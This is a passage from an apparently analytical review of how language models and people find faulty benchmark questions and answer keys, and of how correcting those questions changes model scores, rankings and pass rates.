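Two people labelled 60 questions for comparison with the model's labels. The model's agreement with them on the kind of thinking required, measured by kappa, was 0.69, higher than the 0.60 between the two people. The model had read a worked solution to each question, and its agreement fell to 0.47 without the solutions. But the solutions lowered agreement on how specialised the required knowledge was, from 0.67 to 0.56. It is therefore worth doing a small comparison with human labels for each kind of judgment before trusting a model with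 thousands of questions.

Human review is still important for relevance faults that depend on culture. *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) screened Arabic benchmarks with several models and then had people review the results. Some cultural benchmarks treated stereotypes about particular populations as objectively correct answers. Such a question can be clear and match its answer key without measuring knowledge of a culture.

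### The 98 percent figure for o1

The best-known result on correctness comes from Truong and colleagues, who had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 questions of GSM8K. People judged about 30 of them faulty, and the paper reports that the model identified invalid questions with "98% precision".

The 98 percent figure can't be precision as the paper defines it, the share of flagged questions that are truly faulty. With 30 faulty questions, the model could make at most 30 correct flags. Its precision would be 100 percent if it raised no false alarms and at most 97 percent (30 out of 31) if it raised any. A precision that rounds to 98 percent would need at least 39 correct flags.

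The figure is plausibly accuracy, which would mean that o1 judged 98 of the 100 questions correctly. The paper does not report how many questions o1 flagged or its recall, but two mistakes in 100 would limit the possible values of both.

| The two mistakes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Two missed faults | 100% | 93% |
| One missed fault, one false alarm | 97% | 97% |
| Two false alarms | 94% | 100% |

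On this reading, o1 did very well, but on an easy task. About 28 of the 30 faults were grading faults like the one in the popsicle question. The prompt described how the grader compares the last number in the response with the key, and included an example in which the grader marked "10.00" wrong because the key was "10". o1 also had the responses and their grades. A short program that treats "10.00" and "10" as the same number would catch many of these faults without a language model.

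Only one of the 30 faulty questions had a wrong answer key and only one was ambiguous, so o1 could have missed both and still judged 98 of the 100 questions correctly. The test is good evidence that a model can find formatting problems in a grader, but almost no evidence that it can find the content faults an expert would look for.

### What happens when several models vote

Different models detect different faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested five models on tasks from BIXBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis. Experts had already revised 17 of the tasks and recorded 24 problems. In one task, the official solution adjusts for patients' sex although the instructions never mention it, so a model that follows the instructions gets a different answer. The best model pinpointed 13 of the 24 problems, and the five together found 20.

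The group's recall of 83 percent is among the better results for any LLM reviewer, but a language model decided whether each reported fault matched a problem the experts had identified. Including every fault that any model reports also means including every model's false alarms, which people then have to sort through.

*Adjudicator* (2025) reports both precision and recall, but for category labels rather than benchmark questions. Half of its 1,000 labels were wrong. A single model had a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.38. A council of model agents raised precision to 0.85, but recall only rose to 0.45. When the council could also consult a structured database of facts, precision was 1.00 and recall was 0.98. Most of that gain came from a fixed rule that caught the 485 errors that conflicted with the database's structure. The system found only three of the other 15 errors. A reliable outside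 source seems to help much more than extra model opinions, as long as it covers the fault.

*Jais 3* removes a question only if all three judges vote against it, a rule designed to avoid false alarms. The judges removed 5.3 percent of the questions in 15 Arabic sets. The answer key for one removed question gives NATO 15 members, although it now has 32. Another, about Arab culture, has three equally plausible options but only one keyed answer. The developers released the removed questions, so anyone who reads Arabic can check whether the judges threw out sound ones. The release doesn't show how many faulty questions the judges left in, but there are probably quite a few, because one judge's vote is enough to keep a question.

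### Agents and engineers on SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in which models add features to real software. OpenAI recommended the benchmark on February 23, 2026, but withdrew the recommendation later that year in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit that estimated about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

The audit began with an automated filter that read the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks. In the first, agents explored each project's code and ran its tests several times, which helped them tell whether a model could have worked out an unstated requirement from nearby code. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, forming a view from the instructions, tests and official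 solution before seeing the filter's analysis. Based on their reviews, the audit counts 249 tasks as broken.

The agents and the engineers also recorded what was wrong with each task, and their categories overlapped in 74 percent of cases. OpenAI adds that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task. If "flagged" refers to the 200 tasks the agents flagged, the engineers confirmed all of them, and the agents missed 49 of the 249 tasks the engineers flagged, or about one in five.

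The agents' result is strong, but the pool was already full of faulty tasks. A reviewer who called all 286 tasks broken without reading them would have agreed with the engineers 87 percent of the time. The groups differed most over weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent for the agents.

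Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks. *swe bench pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24 percent of tasks unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, which also counts tasks with weak tests as broken even though they are solvable. Excluding tasks where weak tests were the main fault lowers OpenAI's two figures to about 23 and 25 percent.

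*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised version of the benchmark, found much more to fix. It also started with model reviews. One agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and official solution, and a person checked the problems it flagged. Another model read failed attempts and judged whether the task or the model attempting it was at fault. Together these reviews flagged 200 tasks, coincidentally the same number as OpenAI's agents. The developers eventually repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks.

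At least 280 of those 480 tasks were not among the 200 that the model reviews had flagged. At least 194 of the 480 were not among the 286 that OpenAI's filter picked out. Some of the repairs may have been minor, so these tasks can't all be counted as missed faults, but they are a good reason to doubt that the unflagged tasks were sound.

Weak tests are easy to overlook because reviewers usually start from failures, and a weak test lets models pass. *TestJack* (2026) starts from solutions that passed. Its agent looks for parts of the new code that the tests never run and for requirements that they don't check. It then writes a test to demonstrate the problem, and a second agent compares that test with the task's instructions before accepting it. The test is useful evidence because a person can run it and see whether the solution that had passed now fails.

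### Detectors that depend on models' labels

Researchers also use language models to score other methods of finding faults. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, built a statistical detector from the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions. It extends the Rasch model:

chance of matching the key = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

As before, θ is a model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The chance of matching the answer key is c for the weakest models and d for the strongest. On a sound question, d should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, the strongest models choose another answer, so d should be close to 0.

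For each question, Land and Bikel fit the formula twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and measure how much better the second version explains the answers. They then rank the questions by this difference, largest first. One of the top-ranked questions is about business etiquette in Japan, and the answer marked as better states that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

Another language model, GPT-5.4, labeled the keys wrong for 95 percent of the top 200 questions. It based these labels on several strong models' assessments of the keyed answer and its main rival. The detector also relies on strong models, flagging questions on which they reject the key. If those models shared a misconception, the detector would flag a correct key and GPT-5.4 would label it wrong.

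Land and Bikel call these "weak reference labels", and they read flagged questions themselves to work out where the errors came from. They also assumed that every key in GPQA was correct, because they couldn't judge its specialised questions. Any real fault the detector found there counted as a false alarm, so this could only lower the measured precision. The Japanese example is also clearly wrong, and many of the 200 questions are probably just as clear. But the 95 percent figure measures agreement with a panel of models, and human labels for the same 200 questions would be far more convincing.

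GPT-5.4 also labelled the unflagged questions, which allows an estimate of the detector's recall. The detector flagged 874 questions, of which about 710 (81 percent) had wrong keys or no clear best answer. About 550 (3 percent) of the remaining 18,290 or so had the same faults. The detector therefore found a little over half of the faulty questions, even when judged by labels from the models it depends on.

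Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, compared their detector with expert labels. They replaced the wrong options in multiple-choice questions with the names of cities. This should make the right answer obvious, so a question that models still get wrong is worth checking. Models still failed 30 questions across four benchmarks, but the method itself caused 21 of these failures. For example, if a question asks which option is *not* a mammal, every city is a correct answer.

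Song and Park could check their results for 373 MMLU questions against the expert labels in MMLU-Redux, which mark nine of them as flawed. The city test flagged two questions, both correctly, for a recall of 22 percent. Adding the flags of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, raised recall to 44 percent, but seven of the nine questions it added were false alarms. With only nine flawed questions, catching one more would raise recall by 11 points. Newer models would probably do better. Song and Park recommend the method only for deciding which questions people should read first.

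### Objections to letting models review their own tests

A model that reviews questions may be no better at solving them than the models that take the test. If it can't solve a question, it can't easily tell whether the question is hard or the key is wrong. A reviewer that flags every question where its answer differs from the key works like the filters developers use to build hard benchmarks. With 5 percent of the keys wrong, only 21 percent of its flags would be correct if it also answered 20 percent of the questions with correct keys incorrectly, compared with 84 percent if it answered 1 percent of them incorrectly.

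Model review therefore works best on benchmarks that have become easy, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge, and worst on benchmarks like Humanity's Last Exam at the time of their release. A reviewer can find some faults without solving the question, though, such as by noticing that "$7" and "$7.00" are the same price or that a question mentions a missing photograph. Tools also help, since an agent that runs a test doesn't have to predict the result. For the rest, the reviewer needs an "uncertain" option, and an expert should check the questions marked that way.

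Voting is less reliable when models share mistakes. If three reviewers each object to 10 percent of sound questions, all three will object to about 1 sound question in 1,000 if their mistakes are independent, but 100 in 1,000 if they always make the same mistakes. Real models are somewhere in between. Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that no two had a correlation of 0.8 or more between their patterns of right and wrong answers, and the closest remaining pair reached 0.78. Choosing reviewers from different companies should reduce the overlap, but people have to check some unanimous verdicts to find out how much remains.

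A reviewer may also have seen the benchmark during training. A model that has memorised 2,280 as the answer to the carnival question could give that answer without working it out, and so appear to confirm the key even if the key was hidden. Land and Bikel found that one model, built to score other models' answers, agreed with suspect keys far more often than its peers did, possibly because it had memorised them. Changing the names and numbers in a question is a better safeguard than hiding the key, because the model then has to work out a new answer. Running code gives agents some protection, because the result of a test doesn't depend on what the agent remembers.

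The last objection is that reviewers may judge a question flawed because models fail it, even when it is sound. *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) flagged 462 of 3,465 questions on classical Islamic scholarship because leading models scored badly, two LLM graders disagreed or an answer didn't match its source passage. The benchmark's own experts corrected 112 of these and left the other 350 unchanged. In bioengineering, by contrast, experts had wanted changes to 16 of the 20 hardest questions. The experts on Islamic texts may have been lenient towards their own benchmark, but a model is also more likely to fail a sound question on a subject it has learned less about.

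The prompts include instructions meant to counter this bias. Truong and colleagues tell the model to ignore whether the responses are correct and look only at how the grader treated them. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* includes rules for separating an agent's mistakes from faults in the task. For example, a task is faulty if two competent developers could reasonably read the instructions differently and the tests accept only one reading. To test whether such instructions work, researchers could have the same reviewer judge each question with and without the failed responses, then count how many sound questions it rejects only when it sees the failed responses.

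### What a fair trial would need

A fair test of a model as a reviewer has to include questions it did not flag. Suppose a model flags 60 questions in a benchmark of 1,000 and experts confirm that 45 are faulty. Precision is 75 percent, but recall is unknown. If the experts then read a random 200 of the 940 unflagged questions and find four faulty, the model probably missed about 19 faulty questions in all, and recall is about 70 percent. But finding four in 200 would be unsurprising if the model had missed anywhere from five to 47, so recall could be anywhere from 49 to 90 percent.

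Small checks of flagged questions also leave wide uncertainty about how often the flags are right. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used models to audit the answer keys of a benchmark of medical calculations, and physicians agreed with the models in all seven cases they reviewed. A model whose flags were right only 65 percent of the time would still be right in all seven cases about once in 20 such checks.

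*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) comes closest to a good design. Models reviewed the tasks of a cybersecurity benchmark in two rounds, and experts settled the 107 tasks on which the rounds disagreed. The researchers then sampled 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which the rounds agreed, taking extra tasks from the categories that the models had marked as inconsistent. Two people reviewed each sampled task without seeing the models' labels or reports. Two of the models' labels turned out to be wrong, both of them false alarms.

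The two errors were among the 25 tasks that the reviewers read from a category of 149. That suggests about 12 wrong labels in the category, or 0.85 percent of the 1,400 tasks. The researchers don't treat this as an upper limit, because other categories could contain errors that the sample missed. The same method would work for other benchmarks, provided the sample includes plenty of tasks that the models had passed.

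Researchers sometimes plant faults in benchmark questions so that they know exactly where the faults are. This can overstate how well a model reviews questions if it has memorised the benchmark. If someone changes a correct answer key, the model will detect the mismatch with the key it memorised, but it may approve a key that has been wrong since the benchmark's release. Planting the faults in new questions reduces this risk.

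A trial should also report each kind of fault separately, so that readers can see when a reviewer has found 28 formatting problems but missed the wrong keys. It should include near misses such as the penicillin question, which experts would have to agree are irrelevant. It should also compare the reviewer with simpler methods. In Land and Bikel's study, counting how many of the ten strongest models rejected the key gave a precision of 91.5 percent in the top 200, a few points below the full statistical method.

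For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI could have given its engineers 100 of the 445 unflagged tasks to review, mixed in with the flagged ones. If the engineers had found that ten of those 100 were broken, the estimate for the whole benchmark would have risen from 34 to about 40 percent.

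## What happens to scores and rankings when faulty questions are fixed

After reviewers correct or remove a benchmark's faulty questions, anyone who has the models' responses can rescore them. This is the easiest way to find out whether the faults had any effect, because it requires no data on buyers, patients or regulators. Scores usually rise, sometimes by ten points or more, but the ranking often stays the same.

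### When faulty questions change a ranking

Suppose a share r of a benchmark's questions are faulty. A model gets a share a of the sound questions right, and its responses match the key on a share m of the faulty ones. Its score is

score = (1 − r)a + rm

Suppose 5 percent of a benchmark's questions are faulty. Model A gets 96 percent of the sound questions right and matches the answer key on 10 percent of the faulty ones. Model B gets 95 percent of the sound questions right but matches the answer key on 40 percent of the faulty ones.

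A: 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 91.7%

B: 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 92.25%

B wins, although A is the better model. In general, the better model loses its place when

its lead on sound questions < r / (1 − r) × its rival's lead in matching faulty keys

In this example the right-hand side is about 1.6 points, while A leads by only one point on the sound questions. With the same two models, B would win whenever more than about 3.2 percent of the questions were faulty.

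| Share of faulty questions | Largest lead overturned if the rival matches 10 points more faulty keys | Largest lead overturned if it matches 30 points more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 3.3 points |
| 25% | 3.3 points | 10 points |

If all models match the faulty keys equally often, their ranking can't change, however many questions are faulty. But some models may match the keys more often because they write prices the way the grader expects, as in the popsicle question. Others may have memorised the keys or make the same mistake as the person who wrote them.

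The formula also explains why rankings on old, easy benchmarks are fragile. When the best models all get about 99 percent of the sound questions right, their scores on those questions barely differ, so the faulty questions can determine their order.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found a similar effect in image recognition in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). They estimated that, on average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the network ResNet-50 normally beats the smaller ResNet-18. When they raised the share of originally mislabelled photographs by about six percentage points and scored both networks on corrected labels, ResNet-18 came out ahead. ResNet-50 still won at the actual error rate, so the published ranking held, but rankings on datasets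 with more label errors could be wrong.

### GSM8K, where one error separates first place from third

In the best-known example, Truong and colleagues report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second on GSM8K after the benchmark was revised. They credit the revision to earlier work but don't list the models in the ranking.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave 300 randomly chosen GSM8K questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 badly written questions and corrected the answer key for one more. Across 24 models, the average number of errors fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the apparent mistakes had come from the benchmark.

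On the 274 remaining questions, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini each made one error, five models made two, and four made three. Two more errors would have moved DeepSeek-R1 from joint first place to joint seventh, so its exact rank after the revision means little, and its earlier low rank is more interesting.

If Truong and colleagues' ranking covered the same models and questions, we can estimate how many faulty questions put DeepSeek-R1 third from the bottom on the original sample. The three weakest models made 10, 11 and 19 errors on the cleaned sample. To rank that low, DeepSeek-R1 must have done no better than at least one of them, which means it made at least nine errors. At least eight of those must have been on the 27 faulty questions, compared with about five for the average model. A model that reasons at length may be more likely to notice a contradiction or a second reading, and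 so to give an answer that differs from the key, but the error counts alone can't confirm this.

The average model's five lost points also show that a faulty question often doesn't lower a model's score. Models matched the key on roughly four-fifths of the faulty questions, probably because their answers to ambiguous questions tended to fit the reading the author intended.

Cleaning affected some benchmarks much more than others. Faulty questions accounted for 77 percent of models' errors on SVAMP, a set of simple math word problems, but only 5 percent on MMLU's high-school math questions, where Vendrow and colleagues found two faulty questions out of 270.

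Fixing faulty questions also makes the remaining errors easier to study, because they are now the models' own and can't be dismissed as the result of bad questions. One of these errors led Vendrow and colleagues to discover that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounds up whole numbers. Asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 4,422 students, the model correctly calculated that 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737, but then wrote that the result had to be rounded up and answered 738. It made this mistake 20 percent of the time in similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

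### MMLU, where the reported changes are too large

Gema and colleagues compared ten leading models' scores on five MMLU subjects before and after removing the faulty questions. The most striking result was in virology, where more than half of the sampled questions were faulty and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th on the full set to first on the sound questions.

That overstates the change, because the earlier rank was among the more than 50 models on HELM's list and the later one was among only ten. Among those ten, the model rose from eighth to joint first. Only 43 sound virology questions remained, and the scores imply that the four leaders each got 40 right, only three more than the lowest-ranked model.

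Before the removal, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o both score 60 percent, yet one ranks first and the other third. That couldn't happen if both scores came from the same 100 questions, so the earlier scores probably come from HELM's run on the whole subject. If so, some of the change after the removal comes from using different questions.

In human sexuality, removing faulty questions can't explain the changes in scores. One version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 37 to 94 percent, while GPT-4 fell from 91 to 43 percent. By the formula, even if a fifth of the questions were faulty, deleting them could not raise a score of 37 percent above 46 or lower a score of 91 percent below 89. Models or their safety filters may instead have refused many of the questions in one run but not the other.

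The changes in professional law are smaller and more believable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed in first place, and five of the ten models scored lower without the faulty questions, which suggests that they had matched the answer key more often on those questions than on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared scores on faulty and sound questions separately, and suggest that models may have memorised the keys. But many of these questions are faulty only because they don't specify American law, so a model that applies American law by default will give the keyed answer without having memorised it.

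On this evidence, faulty questions can plausibly change the order of closely matched models in MMLU's worst subjects. We can infer little from it about the overall MMLU ranking, because the estimated error rate for the whole benchmark is 6.49 percent. At that rate, a model that matched the answer key on ten percentage points more of the faulty questions than the leader did could overturn a lead of only about 0.7 points.

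### Large corrections that left the order alone

Humanity's Last Exam had far more faults than GSM8K, but fixing them hardly changed how the models ranked. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the original exam and on their revised version, averaging scores over five attempts at each question. They also reported scores separately for the questions whose wording or answer they had changed.

| Model | Full exam, original | Full exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
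|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The seven models gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points on the full exam. Their order stayed the same, except that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking were no longer tied. On the changed questions alone, the models gained 30 to 40 points, and GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

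A corrected question, unlike a deleted one, still counts toward the score. If a share r of the questions is corrected and a model's accuracy on them goes from m to c, its score on the full exam rises by r(c − m). Dividing a model's gain on the full exam by its gain on the corrected questions therefore gives r, which should be the same for every model. The result is 26 percent for five of the seven models but 24 and 29 percent for the other two, so a few of the published figures must be slightly off.

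Changing a quarter of the questions didn't alter the order of the models, mainly because most were already several points apart. The largest and smallest gains differ by 3.7 points, which is enough to reverse the order of two models with close scores. But the closest pair that wasn't tied, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, happened to gain almost exactly the same amount.

The revision also lowered GPT-5.2's calibration error on the changed questions from 63 to 28. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, so lower is better. Faulty answer keys can make a model's stated confidence seem less trustworthy than it is, because a correct answer given with 90 percent confidence looks like an overconfident mistake when the key is wrong.

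FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, had even more faults but a similar result. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed in June, with changes to 42 percent of the original problems. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all scores rose but the rankings were similar. Epoch AI corrected most of the faulty problems and kept them in the benchmark. The wiki systems-analysis.ru counts 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, which leaves the 338 problems listed on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

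The stable order makes sense if models can almost never match a wrong key in such a benchmark. In a multiple-choice test, a model can pick the wrongly keyed option by guessing or by sharing a misconception. When the answer is a large number or a formula, m is close to zero for every model. Each score is then about (1 − r)a, so the faults lower all the scores by the same proportion without changing their order. The scores can still be badly misleading. If every changed problem (42 percent of the total) had originally had a key that no model could match, a perfect model would have scored 58 percent on the original version. Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on the main tiers of the corrected version.

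The *Jais 3* developers cleaned Arabic benchmarks by removing questions instead of correcting them. From MedAraBench, a medical benchmark, they removed the 18.2 percent of questions that all three LLM judges rejected. The average score rose by 9.3 points, and *Jais 3* reports that rankings on the cleaned benchmarks were essentially unchanged.

Stronger models gained more. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 14.3 points, while Hala-1.2B, a very small model, gained 1.1. Deleting faulty questions raises a score by r(a − m), where r is the share of questions deleted, a is the model's accuracy on the remaining questions, and m is its accuracy on the deleted ones. Gemini's accuracy must therefore have been about 78 points lower on the deleted questions than on the rest, and Hala's about 6 points lower. A weak model does badly on both kinds of question, so deleting the faulty ones raises its score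 little. The faulty questions had narrowed the gap between these two models by 13 points without changing which was ahead.

### Why revised scores can be too high

A higher score on a revised benchmark doesn't prove that the revision made the score more accurate. After Humanity's Last Exam was revised, Grok 4.1 got 43 percent of the changed questions right, but the formula implies it got only about 24 percent of the unchanged ones right. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, got about 48 percent of the unchanged questions and 49 percent of the changed ones. The changed questions seem much easier than the unchanged ones for the weaker model.

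This could be legitimate. An easy question with a wrong key could pass the exam's difficulty filter, and correcting the key would then show how easy it is. The unchanged questions also seem to include those that Zhai and colleagues couldn't verify, and any wrong keys among them would lower the models' accuracy.

A less welcome explanation is that models helped to write the new answers. When a question needed revising, a language model read earlier model responses and proposed a corrected answer, and another chose between the proposals. Human experts made the final decision, and Zhai and colleagues describe the models' output as auxiliary evidence. But when an expert is unsure and several models agree, the models' answer is likely to influence the decision. If the expert accepts a wrong answer, every model that makes the same mistake gains a point.

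This could have happened with the question about speculative decoding, whose revised answer follows the theory. A model that had learned only the theory would gain a point from the revision, even though the original answer was defensible.

Removing questions can also favour the models. Vendrow and colleagues inspected only questions that at least one model had missed, so they could remove faulty questions that had lowered a model's score but not those where every model's answer matched the key. They acknowledge that their count of faulty questions is therefore a minimum. The problem is worse in the Arabic audit. If the judges reject a question because their own answer differs from its key, models that tend to answer as the judges do will probably have missed it, and deleting it raises their scores whether or not the key was wrong.

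Reviewers also introduce new errors. Vendrow and colleagues compared their high-school math labels with those in MMLU-Redux on the 100 questions the two sets shared. The labels disagreed on one question, where an MMLU-Redux reviewer had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. One error in 100 is very good, but it would matter in a benchmark where one question separates the top models.

A better test would have two groups of experts correct the same faulty questions, with only one group seeing the models' answers. If models scored higher on the version by the group that saw their answers, the difference would measure how much those answers had influenced the answer keys. Rescoring with models released after the revision would help less, because new models often make the same mistakes as old ones.

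### Pass marks in human examinations

Faulty questions can change every score without changing the ranking, but whether someone passes an exam with a pass mark depends on their score. Medical and nursing educators have recalculated who would have passed an exam without its badly written questions.

In *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students* (2005), Steven Downing studied four basic science exams taken by first- and second-year medical students. Three raters, who couldn't see how students had done, marked each question as standard or flawed. A flawed question broke a rule of good question writing, for example by offering "none of the above" as an option, so it could still have a correct answer key. Between 36 and 65 percent of the questions on each exam were flawed.

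Downing then treated each exam as two tests, one made up of standard questions and one of flawed questions. Across the four exams, students earned 646 passes on the standard questions and 575 on the flawed ones, or 11 percent fewer. The median difference in pass rates was 3.5 percentage points, with a range from −1 to 35.

Marie Tarrant and James Ware found a different pattern in *Impact of Item-Writing Flaws in Multiple-Choice Questions on Student Achievement in High-Stakes Nursing Assessments* (2008). A panel of four reviewed ten exams from a nursing programme in Hong Kong and judged 47.3 percent of the questions flawed. Tarrant and Ware compared students' results on each full exam with their results on its unflawed questions alone.

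| | Exam as given | Unflawed questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 779 (94.3%) | 748 (90.6%) |
| Scored 80% or more | 120 (14.5%) | 173 (20.9%) |

Removing the flawed questions reduced the number of passes by 31 and increased the number of high scores by 53. Tarrant and Ware concluded that flawed questions had penalised the best students more than the borderline ones. This fits the scoring formula. A badly written question can help a weak student by giving away its answer, which makes m higher than a. It can also confuse a student who knows the subject well, which makes m lower than a.

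But part of the result may come from having fewer questions. Luck matters more in a short test, so more students end up with very low or very high scores. Suppose a student has a 55 percent chance of getting each question right and needs 50 percent to pass. The student would fail a 100-question exam about 13 percent of the time and a 50-question exam about 20 percent of the time. Removing nearly half of the questions at random would also have increased both failures and high marks. Comparing the unflawed questions with random selections of the same size would have separated the effect of removing flawed questions from the effect of shortening the test.

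The same check would work whenever researchers remove many questions from an AI benchmark. In virology, for example, they could draw random sets of 43 questions from the full list and see how often the ranking changes as much as it did when they removed the faulty questions.

The two exam studies also compare different things. Downing compared students' results on flawed and sound questions, while Tarrant and Ware examined what happens if examiners drop the flawed questions. Only the second comparison describes a choice an examiner could make. Neither study tried rewriting the flawed questions, which would have kept the exams at their original length.

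All these results are recalculations. The nursing students kept their original grades, and nobody knows whether the 31 extra passes led to worse nurses. The practical effects of correcting benchmark rankings are also unknown. DeepSeek-R1's rise on GSM8K made no difference to buyers who had already chosen it for its price or who never looked at GSM8K.

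## How the practical effects of flagged questions can be measured

Rescoring shows how a correction changes the scores, but not whether anyone ends up with a better or worse AI system. Researchers can find that out in four ways: test whether scores predict real-world results better without the flagged questions, compare models trained on faulty questions with models trained on corrected ones, calculate how much worse off someone would be after choosing the wrong system, or observe how people choose when they see different scores. Most of the existing evidence comes from the first two methods, and very little of it concerns flagged questions specifically.

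### Predicting results outside the benchmark

If flagged questions distort a score, correcting them should make the score a better guide to how models perform in practice. Salaudeen and colleagues call an evaluation's ability to predict later outcomes "predictive validity". To test whether corrections improve it, researchers need a real outcome for each model, such as the share of its code that a software project accepts. They can then check whether the original or the corrected scores track that outcome more closely.

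The test requires a record of how every model answered every question. Leaderboards often publish only averages, and nobody can recalculate an average without particular questions unless they have the individual results. Jiang and colleagues have started OpenEval, a public collection of question-by-question results, to make this kind of analysis possible.

The closest existing study of coding is by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It recruited four maintainers of three of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 fixes written by five AI models, including 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each fix into the project, without knowing who or what had written it. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent, so their decisions vary a good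 deal. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would not merge about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

METR studied the benchmark as a whole, not its flagged problems. Maintainers rejected some fixes because the code quality was poor, and they would have done so even if the tests had no faults. The models also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, which human programmers usually do.

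The same method could measure the effect of flagged problems. OpenAI's audit found about 82 faulty problems among the benchmark's 500, so METR's sample of 95 probably includes about 16 of them. Maintainers could review the fixes that failed the tests on those 16 problems and on 16 sound problems of similar difficulty. If they accepted many more of the failed fixes on the faulty problems, the faults would be causing the tests to reject useful work. METR had maintainers review 31 failed fixes, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. But suspected faults weren't the reason METR chose those problems, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19 percent.

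A medical trial found an even weaker link between scores and results. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Each person used one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using those models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, and the control group did better.

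The researchers also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. These scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while its users scored below 20 percent.

This trial didn't separate flagged questions from the rest either. Truong and colleagues had found faults in MedQA, so someone could rescore the models without the flagged questions, but the link would probably stay weak. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out important information, which changing an answer key wouldn't fix. Each of the ten medical scenarios also had only about 24 MedQA questions. With so few questions, a model with a true score of 80 percent would often score eight points higher or lower, so chance alone would weaken the link.

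### How many models a prediction study needs

Three or five models are enough to show that benchmark scores overstate real performance, but far too few to compare two versions of a score. If five models' scores had a correlation of 0.80 with some real outcome, the 95 percent confidence interval for that correlation would run from −0.28 to 0.99. With 50 models, it would run from 0.67 to 0.88.

Comparing two versions of a score on the same models is easier, because much of the luck affects both versions equally. Suppose that correcting a benchmark raises its correlation with the outcome from 0.80 to 0.85, and that the original and corrected scores correlate at 0.98. Researchers would need about 40 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. At METR's rate of about 59 reviews per model, that would take nearly 2,400 reviews.

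The models would also have to be fairly independent, since forty versions of three companies' products would provide much less evidence than forty unrelated models.

Researchers can learn more from a small number of models by comparing individual tasks instead of total scores. In METR's study, tests graded every fix, and maintainers judged most of the fixes that passed. Researchers could check whether the tests and maintainers disagree more often on flagged problems. That would show whether flagging finds problems with misleading results, but not whether correcting them would improve the ranking.

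### Random removal as a control

Some flagged questions have no clear right answer, so researchers delete them instead of correcting them. But deleting questions can change the scores. For example, Epoch AI leaves 16 of the 500 problems out of its tests, according to its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. If a model solved all the other problems and none of these, leaving them out would raise its score by 3.2 points. The real difference is probably much smaller, since at least one earlier run solved 11 of the 16.

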